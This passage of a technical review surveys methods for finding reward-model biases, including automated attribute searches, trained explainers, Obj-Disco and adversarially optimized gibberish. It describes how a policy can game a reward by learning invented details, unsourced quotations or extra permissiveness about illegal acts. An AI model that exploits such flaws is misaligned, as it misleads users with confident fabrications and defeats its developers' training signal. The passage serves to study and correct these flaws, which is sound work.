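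Over five rounds, the search tested about 320 attributes per topic, using only one rewriter, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to save money. Wang and colleagues then put the final ten or so candidates for each topic through a stricter test on new prompts, with edits by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They also removed duplicates and anything people wouldn't find undesirable, which left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics.

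They tested the candidate criteria on a third set of prompts. For each criterion, they took the three rewriters' p-values, doubled the middle one and multiplied by 17 to account for the number of candidates. A criterion passed if the result was below 0.01, so it could pass even if one rewriter's p-value was high. For example, p-values of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.6 give 0.0034, which passes.

### Ten confirmed biases

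Ten of the 17 candidates met both criteria. Three raised the score but the judge wasn't clearly against them, two met only the judge's criterion, and two met neither. The table gives a selection, with results for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku and Grok in that order.

| Attribute | Topic | Bias strength | Judge's win rate | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | opinions on politics | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | yes |
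| Quotation from a named official, without a source | made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | yes |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% | yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | conspiracy theories | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% | yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | no |
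| Long bullet points | ideas for TikTok videos | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | no |

The result for gathering evidence is weaker than it looks. Only GPT-5 mini's edits both raised the score and drew an objection from the judge. Claude Haiku's edits only raised the score, and Grok's only drew an objection. The attribute still passed because the test applies the two criteria separately, so a different pair of rewriters can meet each one. The same is true of another confirmed attribute, describing the mistakes that get people caught doing something unethical. If at least two rewriters had to meet both criteria, eight attributes would be confirmed rather than ten.

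"Hope this helps!" isn't a bias by their definition because the judge was indifferent to it. It could still matter more in training than triple spaces, because ordinary language models sometimes end a reply with such phrases but almost never put three spaces between words. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.9 points multiplies the probability of a response with the phrase by about 8,000 relative to one without it.

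### Triple spaces

Wang and colleagues found the triple-space bias the most surprising, and traced how the search arrived at it:

| Step | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

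The search that found the reward model's bias toward triple spaces began with a typo in one of the sampled responses. The reward model gave lower scores to responses with typos and doubled words, so neither attribute was a bias. They presumably stayed in the search because the judge rated them so low that few other candidates did better on that criterion. Variations on them then led to triple spaces, which the reward model scored higher. None of the sampled responses had triple spaces, so nobody could have found this bias just by reading the top-scoring ones.

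The effect of triple spaces depends heavily on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tested them on all 20 topics, bias strength ranged from +2.37 for requests to confirm a conspiracy theory to −3.68 for drafting a workplace email. It was positive for thirteen topics and negative for seven, with an average of only 0.07. A search over a broad mixture of prompts would probably have missed the bias, and it would be wrong to describe it as a general preference for extra spaces.

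The effect of ordinary formatting can also depend on the prompt. Adding a list barely changed the score on 512 varied prompts (+0.02) but raised it by 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide. Bold text added 0.39 points on the varied prompts and 1.04 on the how-to guides. Christian and colleagues used gradient search and found an effect in the same direction for one-word answers in a different reward model, but the effect on ordinary responses is far smaller.

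### Invented details

One topic consisted of questions about plausible events that never happened. The search found that adding a made-up quotation from an official raised the score. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference and wrote their own attribute, which called for specific invented details that weren't obviously wrong.

This attribute had a bias strength of +2.52, with a margin of error of 0.51, which is about twice the score difference for the quotation. From this gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 93% of people would choose the version with the invented details, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time. The researchers speculate that such scores could be one reason why language models trained on human preferences become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

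The search's description was too narrow. Someone who read only the list of confirmed biases might have concluded that the reward model overrates quotations and retrained it on examples with fake quotations. The retrained model might still have given high scores to invented dates and place names. The automated search stops at the best version of an attribute that it tried, so it makes sense to test broader and narrower versions after an attribute is confirmed.

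### Whether refining the guesses helps

To test whether repeated refinement helps, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 attributes per topic. One proposed all the attributes at once, and the other two refined them over three and five rounds. The five-round search found the best combination of strong, varied biases, and the one-shot search did worst. However, they ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any biases that passed validation. The triple-space bias is better evidence for refinement, because the attribute was absent from the original samples.

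In another experiment, Wang and colleagues planted biases to see whether the first step would detect them. They added a fixed bonus to the score of any response that opened with a word like "Sure", had section headers or contained a list. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score. The language model often proposed the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. They take this to mean that the model doesn't propose only attributes that separate high scores from low ones. It may partly be listing ways the responses differ, and the later tests then determine which ones matter.

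The language model was most likely to propose a planted attribute when some responses had it and others didn't. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none had it, which is the same difficulty that limits best-of-n. Each rate comes from only ten attempts, and the experiment tested only the initial proposals, but the results suggest that the search is unlikely to miss a bias that is both strong and common in the samples.

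### Training a model to write the explanations

Wang and colleagues' search has to be rerun for every topic. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model that can explain any pair of scored responses in one step. It reads the prompt and the two responses and writes short statements about what the reward model favored, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity".

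The explainer first learns to imitate explanations from GPT-4o. It then writes several candidate explanations for each pair of responses, and another language model tests each candidate with two edits. One edit adds the attribute named in the explanation to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score. The other removes the attribute from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become preferred examples, and the rest become rejected ones. The explainer trains on these examples with direct preference optimization, Rafailov and colleagues' method for learning from comparisons without a separate reward model.

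The table shows how often explanations passed both tests on 300 new pairs per reward model. The last two columns give results for an explainer with 4 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Jiang and colleagues' method | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 21% | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) | 23% | 35% | 27% | 41% |
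| RM-Mistral (7 billion) | 19% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

Feedback helped in every case, and the explainer ended up outperforming GPT-4o, the model it was trained to imitate. The advantage was smallest for RM-Mistral but held up across three training runs. More than half of the explanations still failed at least one of the two tests, so a single explanation is only a hypothesis until it is tested.

An explanation can pass both tests whether or not the reward model scored the better response higher. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the task is to solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, and the correct answer is $v = -1$. One response gives numbered steps that end in 24, while the other just states that the answer is 4. Both are wrong, but RM-Mistral scored the worked solution 2.4 points higher. Removing its step-by-step explanation lowered its score by 3.6 points, more than enough to account for the difference.

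He and colleagues also combined explanations of many pairs into general statements about RM-Mistral. One is that it favors direct answers with little unnecessary commentary, and another is that it favors padding that adds length without substance. Each may be true for some prompts, much as triple spaces raise the score on some topics and lower it on others. He and colleagues used the statements about undesirable attributes to write retraining examples, which made all three reward models more robust than the same amount of ordinary data did. But the general statements don't specify when they apply, which someone would need to know to predict a score.

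### Working back from what a policy learned

All of these methods explain the scores a reward model gives, whether or not a policy would ever learn to write the texts being scored. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) instead starts from a policy that has already trained on the score. Its method, Obj-Disco, looks for changes in how the policy writes across copies saved at several points during training.

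It approximates the score with a small number of objectives stated in ordinary language, such as "increase response length". A language model rates each response from 0 to 1 on every objective, and a simple function combines the ratings. In the linear case,

$$r(x,y) \approx w_0 + w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_k r_k(x,y)$$

The method adds one objective at a time. It finds the prompts where the current formula predicts the score worst and shows a language model how the responses to them changed over training. The language model suggests objectives that might explain the remaining error, and the method selects the one that reduces that error most. It keeps the objective only if several language models rate responses on it consistently and the ratings of the policy's responses follow a regular trend during training.

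Chen and colleagues then test the objectives by training a new policy on them instead of the original score. They score both the new policy and the original trained policy with the original reward model, then divide the new policy's average score by the original policy's. The ratio was consistently above 90% for both open reward models and known, artificial rewards.

This figure is hard to interpret for an ordinary reward model, because the zero point of the model's scores is arbitrary. Suppose the policy's average score was 8 before training and 10 afterward. A new policy that learned nothing from the objectives would still get a ratio of 80%, and adding 90 to every score would raise that to 98%. The fraction of the improvement recovered would be a better measure, since adding a constant doesn't affect it. In a more informative test, human participants saw a response from the original trained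 policy and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the response from Obj-Disco's policy 36% of the time, compared with 27% for the best alternative method and 21% for the untrained model.

In a case study, Chen and colleagues trained a policy on an open reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. One run of Obj-Disco identified greater specificity (weight 0.35), longer responses (0.27) and more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08) as objectives. It found at least one undesirable objective in 59% of 34 runs. A language model that was given a random sample of responses and proposed all the objectives at once never found one. Searching the prompts with the largest errors apparently helps find small but worrying effects, though a single run would still miss them about two times in five.

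This approach needs a complete training run, so developers can't use it to find problems before they train a policy. It also finds only what that policy learned. It would probably miss the triple-space bias, because a policy that doesn't write triple spaces gets no reward for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the texts in their own results may be very far from anything a policy would write.

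### Edits that change more than one thing

The tests depend on edits that change only the intended attribute. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters to preserve length, style and tone, and in over 95% of cases GPT-5 mini rated the edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. But GPT-5 mini had also written a third of the edits.

Adding long bullet points to ideas for TikTok videos raised the score by 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini made the edits, but by less than a point with each of the other two rewriters. GPT-5 mini produced the largest effect for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. The search used only GPT-5 mini, so it probably selected some attributes for side effects of that model's edits, much as best-of-n selects responses that the reward model overrates. Using all three rewriters from the start would cost more but make this less likely.

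One example edit from He and colleagues clearly changes more than its target attribute, which is asking the user which type of wave they mean. The edit puts this clarifying question in place of an irrelevant one about waves on the moon at the end of the original response. The score rises by 2.5 points, but some of that may come from deleting the irrelevant question. Removing a request for clarification from a better response lowers the score by only 0.3 points.

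Several of Wang and colleagues' confirmed biases may have a similar problem. They print three examples each for the made-up quotations, the mental health suggestion and the mistakes that get people caught. In eight of these nine examples, the original response declines to answer, sometimes in only a few words. Adding a sentence to "I can't help with that" makes it several times longer, whatever the instructions say about length. The reward model might score almost any extra sentence higher than a bare refusal. Adding a neutral sentence to the same refusals would test this. (The triple-space bias is safe from this objection, since the edit adds no words.)

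Another precaution is to edit twice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) generates a baseline response, a rewrite and a rewrite of the rewrite. If the first rewrite removes an attribute and the second restores it, comparing the two rewrites cancels out any changes in wording that the rewriter makes every time. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the rewriter should also produce both versions, but to save money they used the original response as the version without the attribute, so their results may partly reflect such changes.

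### Relying on a language model as judge

The second criterion depends on how good the judge is. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge not to matter much, because their examples look clearly worse to a human reader. This is convincing for triple spaces, but less so for a suggestion to see a mental health professional, which some people might find considerate and others condescending. Apart from the researchers' own check, people didn't judge these pairs systematically.

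The judge, like Adv-RM's second reward model, can't be used to detect an attribute that the reward model overrates if it overrates that attribute too. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an automated search for biases in language model judges, in which another language model reads the judge's mistakes and its explanations of them. Running such a search on the judge first would at least show which attributes it can't be trusted to assess.

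### Attributes nobody proposes

Open-ended proposals can find much more than a fixed list of 15 attributes, but a person or model still has to put each attribute into words. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues report in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases related to the order of answers and to the styles of particular language models. A language model's style may consist of many small habits that no single sentence captures, and adding them all would be hard without rewriting the whole response. Wang and colleagues tell the proposer to avoid attributes that need major changes, so their search would probably miss this kind of bias.

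Gibberish is a more extreme case. A rewriter could add a particular string to a response, but the high-scoring sequences Zhang and colleagues found shared no obvious attribute that a language model could name. Wang and colleagues also tried searching the reward model for internal features that undesirably raise the score, which doesn't require guessing an attribute first. Their initial attempts were less successful, but they still think the approach is worth pursuing.

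They also search only for bad attributes that raise the score, not for good ones that lower it. They point out that the setup works for any two models, so swapping the reward model and the judge would reveal what the reward model underrates. The proposer would then have to look among low-scoring responses for common attributes that the judge rates as good, such as plainly refusing to confirm something false.

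## Whether extreme texts are typical of the reward model or artifacts of the search

A strange text with a very high score may exaggerate a preference that affects all the scores a reward model gives. Suppose annotators slightly favored well-formatted answers, and the reward model learned to add a fraction of a point for each heading or bold phrase. A search that keeps adding formatting will produce a text that scores higher than any ordinary answer. The text may be absurd, but it makes the preference easy to see.

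Alternatively, the text may be so unlike the training data that no training example had much bearing on its score. A network returns a number for every input, and a long enough search will find inputs for which that number happens to be large. Reading such a text shows that the reward model can go wrong on it, but not how the model scores responses that people and language models actually write.

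The extreme texts seem to include both typical preferences of the reward model and artifacts of the search. Gradient search for high scores added bold markers to one-word answers, and bold text also slightly raised the scores of ordinary responses in a different reward model. But the same method, when used to find the lowest scores, produced angle brackets and programming terms, which probably don't exaggerate anything annotators disliked.

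### What the training loss leaves open

The Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model $r$, written $\mathcal{L}(r)$, depends only on the scores of responses that appear in the comparisons. Let $g$ be any function that is zero for all of those responses, whatever its values elsewhere. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(r + g) = \mathcal{L}(r)$$

Suppose $g$ adds 50 points to one string of gibberish, subtracts 50 from another, and leaves all other scores unchanged. If neither string is in the comparison data, the reward models $r$ and $r+g$ fit that data equally well. Almost all strings are missing from the data, because Llama 3's vocabulary allows about $10^{102}$ responses of twenty tokens, and a million comparisons cover at most two million responses.

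In practice, a reward model can't set each text's score separately. Its parameters affect the scores of many texts, so training it to score one clear explanation higher also raises the scores of similar explanations. This is why reward models work on new responses. But training also changes the scores of gibberish as a side effect, and nobody checked those scores.

Suppose the training responses are between 100 and 500 words long and, other things equal, each extra word adds 0.01 points. One reward model might keep adding points beyond 500 words, while another levels off there. Both fit the data, but their scores for a 2,000-word response differ by 15 points. A search for the first model's highest-scoring text would return something extremely long. The preference for length would be real, since the model also rewards length between 100 and 500 words, but the size of the bonus would depend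 on how the model happened to extrapolate. An extreme text can therefore be partly typical of the reward model and partly an artifact of the search.

The base model also influences scores that the preference comparisons don't determine. Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models rank words differently even after identical preference training. Across the ten public reward models they studied, the choice of base model on its own accounts for about 27% of the variance in how much the token rankings differ. An extreme text may therefore reflect the data the base model was trained on rather than the annotators' choices. It still wouldn't be an artifact of the search, because a preference inherited from the base model can also affect the scores of ordinary responses.

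### Why the lowest scores are less reliable

The preference data probably constrain the bottom of the scale less than the top. A chosen response is often about as good as an answer to its prompt can get. A rejected response usually comes from a similar language model and lost only because the other response was better. It might contain an error or be a bit dull, but it is far from the worst thing someone could write.

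Some datasets include hateful or dangerous rejected responses, which may be why slurs appear at the bottom of some one-token lists. Even then, the loss does little to rank terrible responses against each other. Annotators rarely have to compare two of them, such as a slur and a row of brackets. When a terrible response is paired with a decent one, it soon scores about five points lower, and after that the loss barely reduces its score further.

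Developers are also less likely to notice mistakes at the bottom of the score range. Policy training moves toward high scores, so developers eventually see what the reward model overrates and can collect new comparisons to correct it. A policy seldom writes very low-scoring text, except after an accident like the reversed sign in OpenAI's early experiment. This fits the one-token results, where the reward models' rankings agreed much more closely on the best answers than on the worst. A lowest-scoring text therefore needs more corroboration than a highest-scoring one before anyone treats it as evidence of what the reward model penalizes.

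### The same dispute about images

Researchers have argued for years about whether synthetic images show what an image network responds to in ordinary photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such images help people predict a network's behavior.

Participants saw reference images for one feature map of GoogLeNet, a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. Some reference images were synthetic, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, and others were real photographs that produced extreme activations. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline.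 Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. Photographs also made them more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right.

So the synthetic images were informative, but less so than a few real photographs. This was also true for people with experience of such networks, and for feature maps that the researchers had picked because their synthetic images were easy to interpret. The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 gave the same result.

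The test was deliberately easy because one of the two new photographs came from the highest activations and the other from the lowest. Most photographs fall in between, and a picture that maximizes an activation may not show features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum. Real photographs also had an advantage as references because the test used photographs. But this advantage is fair if the goal is to predict what happens with ordinary inputs.

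A similar experiment with reward models would show people either best-of-n winners or texts found by gradient search, then ask them which of two ordinary responses the model scores higher. No one seems to have run it. The image results suggest that best-of-n winners would help people more than texts from gradient search. They also suggest showing several examples from both ends of the scale, since participants tended to do better with nine images than with one, and better when they saw minimally activating images as well as maximally activating ones.

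In *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann and colleagues gave people the harder task of predicting which of two patches of a photograph would change a unit's activation more if covered. Synthetic images helped slightly, but no more than real ones did.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, showed that feature visualizations can be misleading. They modified networks so that feature visualization produced arbitrary pictures, while the networks' behavior on ordinary photographs stayed practically the same. They also found that unmodified networks process synthetic images and photographs along different internal paths. The modification works because good behavior on ordinary inputs places few limits on behavior elsewhere, which is also why $g$ can take any value away from the training data.

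Using only natural text doesn't completely solve the problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated parts of BERT, an early language model. The top sentences from one dataset seemed to share a clear theme, but those from another dataset suggested a different one. Best-of-n winners could mislead in the same way if they all came from one base model or one kind of prompt.

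### Patterns that predict without making sense

A text that looks meaningless to people may still contain something that predicts their choices. The best-known argument of this kind is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. They altered photographs very slightly so that a classifier mistook, for example, a dog for a cat. They then labeled the altered photograph "cat" and trained a new network only on images altered and labeled this way. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs much better than chance. The alterations must have contained patterns that help distinguish cats from dogs but that people don't notice.

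Preference data probably contain similar patterns. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues tested whether responses got higher or lower scores when they were more typical of one language model than of others. The correlation between typicality and score averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for each of the five reward models, it was between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative, for at least some language models. A reader might never notice a language model's style, but a reward model could learn it if that language model wrote many of the chosen responses.

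The argument applies less well to gibberish. The altered photographs were almost identical to real ones, whereas two thousand tokens of nonsense don't resemble any response in the training data. A reward model also predicts choices rather than identifying objects. If a style goes with good answers only because a good language model wrote them, a policy can imitate the style without improving its answers, and the style then stops predicting quality.

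The experiment could be adapted to reward models. Researchers could pair high-scoring gibberish with low-scoring gibberish, label the high-scoring text as preferred, and train a new reward model only on these pairs. If the new model predicted human choices between ordinary responses better than chance, the gibberish would contain patterns that influence people's choices, or at least correlate with them. This would be stronger evidence than reading the gibberish could provide, but apparently nobody has tried it.

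### Five tests for an extreme text

The easiest test is a random-token baseline, which means scoring random strings of the same length as the text the search found. If they score just as high, the reward model overrates strange text in general, and the particular words don't matter. If they score low, the search found something specific, but not necessarily something the reward model generally prefers, since a search that exploited a quirk would also beat random strings.

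A better way to tell an exaggerated preference from a quirk is to check whether the score rises with the attribute over the range found in ordinary responses. For example, one could score the same answer with zero, one, two and five bold phrases. If the preference is an exaggerated one, even one or two should raise the score somewhat. If the score stays flat and then jumps at an amount nobody would write, the extreme text is a poor guide to how the model scores ordinary responses.

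A good test of whether high scores depend on an attribute varies that attribute and holds the rest of the response constant. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B have a correlation of 0.27 with response length. Yet Fein and colleagues count this model among the newer reward models that penalize padding when correctness is held constant. The correlation may arise because longer responses in the benchmark are better.

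Another test is to score the same text with other reward models. If models from different developers give it high scores, the cause is probably something they share, such as annotators' tastes or the writing in pretraining data. One can also train the same reward model several times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data. If a text's score differs between these runs, the training data didn't determine it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

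Disagreement between differently trained reward models is harder to interpret, because the developers may have used training data with opposite preferences. Both models' preferences may then be real rather than artifacts of the search.

The most direct way to test whether an attribute affects the score outside the extremes is to edit that attribute in ordinary responses, provided that someone can describe it and the edit changes little else.

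Finally, one can train a policy against the reward model with a KL penalty and see whether it starts to write the text or develops the attribute. This test is the most relevant for developers, but it also takes the most compute. A negative result doesn't show that the reward model lacks the preference, because the result may depend on $\beta$, the base model or the length of training. A positive result is clearer, provided the attribute becomes more common than it was in the base model.

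### Biases in ordinary answers

Fein and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they found biases without searching for extreme texts. They tested four recent reward models and an older one from OpenAssistant on short answers and math solutions that a person might write.

To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues used school math problems, each with a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477). A reward model that ignores padding should choose the concise and padded correct solutions over the wrong one equally often, but none of the five models did. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance with the concise version but chose the padded version much more often. Several of the newer models chose the concise version more often, and sometimes preferred a wrong solution to a padded correct one. Their developers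 had selected training data to avoid rewarding length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have gone too far.

They also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. When the correct answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. In another test, which included only questions that the reward model otherwise got right, the user suggested an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored it 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

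These are much better candidates for typical behavior than a single extreme text, because the answers are ordinary, the comparisons hold most other things constant, and the effects appear in every model tested. But the length effect goes in opposite directions in different models, so appearing in only one reward model isn't by itself a good reason to dismiss a bias found by an intensive search.

Fein and colleagues located some of these biases inside the networks. For hedging, they computed the average internal activity for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference as a direction. Removing that direction reduced the penalty for hedging. A similar correction for length also worked when they used the reward models to choose among 64 answers to each new math problem. The average absolute correlation between score and length within each prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, while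 the accuracy of the selected answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same procedure could test whether an extreme text gets its score through the same internal path as ordinary text. If removing the direction for formatting lowered the score of a heavily formatted extreme text by a similar proportion, the exaggeration explanation would be much more convincing. The test only works for biases that a few directions capture. Fein and colleagues couldn't use this procedure to reduce agreement with users' incorrect suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

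### Applying the tests to three results

Triple spaces, invented details and optimized gibberish all raised the scores of the same Llama-based Skywork reward model, which makes them easier to compare.

| Test | Triple spaces | Invented details | Optimized gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-token baseline | Unnecessary, as the words don't change | Unnecessary, as the text is readable | Random tokens score far lower |
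| Rises over the ordinary range | Untested | Only indirect evidence | No, in the one setting tested |
| Agreement across models and seeds | Untested | Untested, but five models penalize hedging | Two models fooled, by different texts |
| Edits to ordinary responses | Raise the score on some topics and lower it on others | Raise the score clearly | Untested |
| Policy trained with a KL penalty | Untested | Untested | Untested |

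Nobody has run the last test for any of the three, but anyone who knows how often the base model writes such text can roughly predict the result from the formula for the ideal policy.

For triple spaces, it would help to know whether double spaces have half the effect, and whether other reward models share the bias.

None of the responses that Wang and colleagues sampled contained triple spaces. For questions about politics, the bonus for triple spaces averaged about 1.2 points across the three rewriters, which at $\beta = 0.1$ makes such responses about 100,000 times more likely relative to others. If the base model uses triple spaces in one response in a billion, the ideal policy would use them in about one in 10,000. A policy would therefore probably not learn to use them, although the reward model clearly has the flaw.

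The preference for invented details is the one most likely to apply everywhere. The edited responses are readable, and the bonus of about 2.5 points is large. Wang and colleagues also told the rewriters in this test not to change whether a response refused or complied, so the higher scores shouldn't come from turning refusals into answers, though added length may explain some of the effect. Fein and colleagues measured a related flaw, a penalty for hedging, in this reward model and four others. In both cases, an answer scores higher for sounding more certain than it should.

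Language models also invent things without encouragement. Of the sampled responses to questions about made-up events, 1.6% already contained an unsourced quotation from an official, the narrower attribute that Wang and colleagues' search found. Adding such a quotation raised the score by about 1.2 points on average. If every response with a quotation got this bonus, the optimal policy would include a quotation in about 5% of responses at $\beta = 1$, 48% at $\beta = 0.3$ and nearly all of them at $\beta = 0.1$. Unsourced quotations are therefore a much more urgent problem than triple spaces, even though the two bonuses are almost the same size.

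Optimized gibberish easily passes the random-token test. We would expect this if the training comparisons don't determine scores far from the data, since some nonsense would then score very low and some very high, and a search would find the high-scoring texts. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the test that the high scores aren't just an effect of unfamiliar inputs.

The other evidence also suggests a quirk rather than an exaggeration. The score jumped near the end of the sequence instead of rising steadily. Separate generators produced text that the Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models scored too highly. Zhang and colleagues note that the patterns differed between targets and between token mappings. They didn't test whether text written for one model also scores too highly on the other. Both targets come from the same developer, so even successful transfer might reflect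 shared training data.

A KL penalty probably keeps a policy away from this gibberish, even though the difference in reward is large. The best gibberish scored about 26 points above GPT-5's answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the gibberish's probability relative to such answers by $e^{260}$, or about $10^{113}$. But the 133-token text that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling had a log-probability of about −10 nats per token. At that rate, a 2,048-token text would have a log-probability below −20,000 nats, and a gain of 260 would be negligible.

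However, Zhang and colleagues' texts are highly repetitive, and language models predict repetition well once it has started. If only the first 26 tokens had a surprisal of about 10 nats each and the rest were almost certain, the total would also be about 260 nats. Settling this would require measuring the texts' probability under an ordinary language model.

Even if the ideal policy wrote gibberish, ordinary training might never reach that policy, because the gibberish scored high only near its full length. A policy that began drifting toward such text would probably score lower long before it scored higher.

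### Why Starling and Skywork gave such different results

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues searched for texts that Starling would score highly and found none above 2.24, about 2.6 points higher than the apparent average for Llama's ordinary responses. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues' gibberish for the Llama-based Skywork model averaged 43.78. The two experiments differ in at least three ways, so these results don't establish that newer reward models are easier to fool or that the earlier search was too weak.

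The reward models have different base models and training data, and their scores may not have the same spread.

The Skywork texts were also about fifteen times as long as Starling's, at up to 2,048 tokens compared with 133. The texts from at least one of Zhang and colleagues' generators would probably have looked harmless if they had been cut to Starling's length. But a high score doesn't always require a long text. Gradient search on a small Gemma-based reward model reached 9.68 with about twenty tokens, more than twice the score of that model's best single token.

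The methods also differed. Kwa and colleagues improved individual texts through 1,000 iterations of token swaps, with only three candidate tokens per position. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator, which could apply what it learned on one prompt to all the others. It could also learn to produce whole patterns of tokens, whereas a swap changes only one. A single pass through their 10,000 training prompts, with eight responses each, involves scoring 80,000 responses.

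Running both methods on both reward models at both lengths, eight experiments in all, would separate these causes. If the generator also found very high scores for Starling at 2,048 tokens, the reward model would matter less than the search. If it failed on Starling but succeeded on Skywork, the difference would come from the reward models. Repeating the runs with several seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

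For policy training, the two results may differ less than their scores do. The Skywork text's lead over ordinary answers was about ten times as large as the Starling text's, but the text was fifteen times as long. If each token were equally improbable, the Skywork gibberish would add fewer points per nat of KL divergence than the Starling text, which already added very few. Repetition could reverse this comparison by making some tokens more probable, so anyone who publishes a high-scoring text should also report its probability under the base model.
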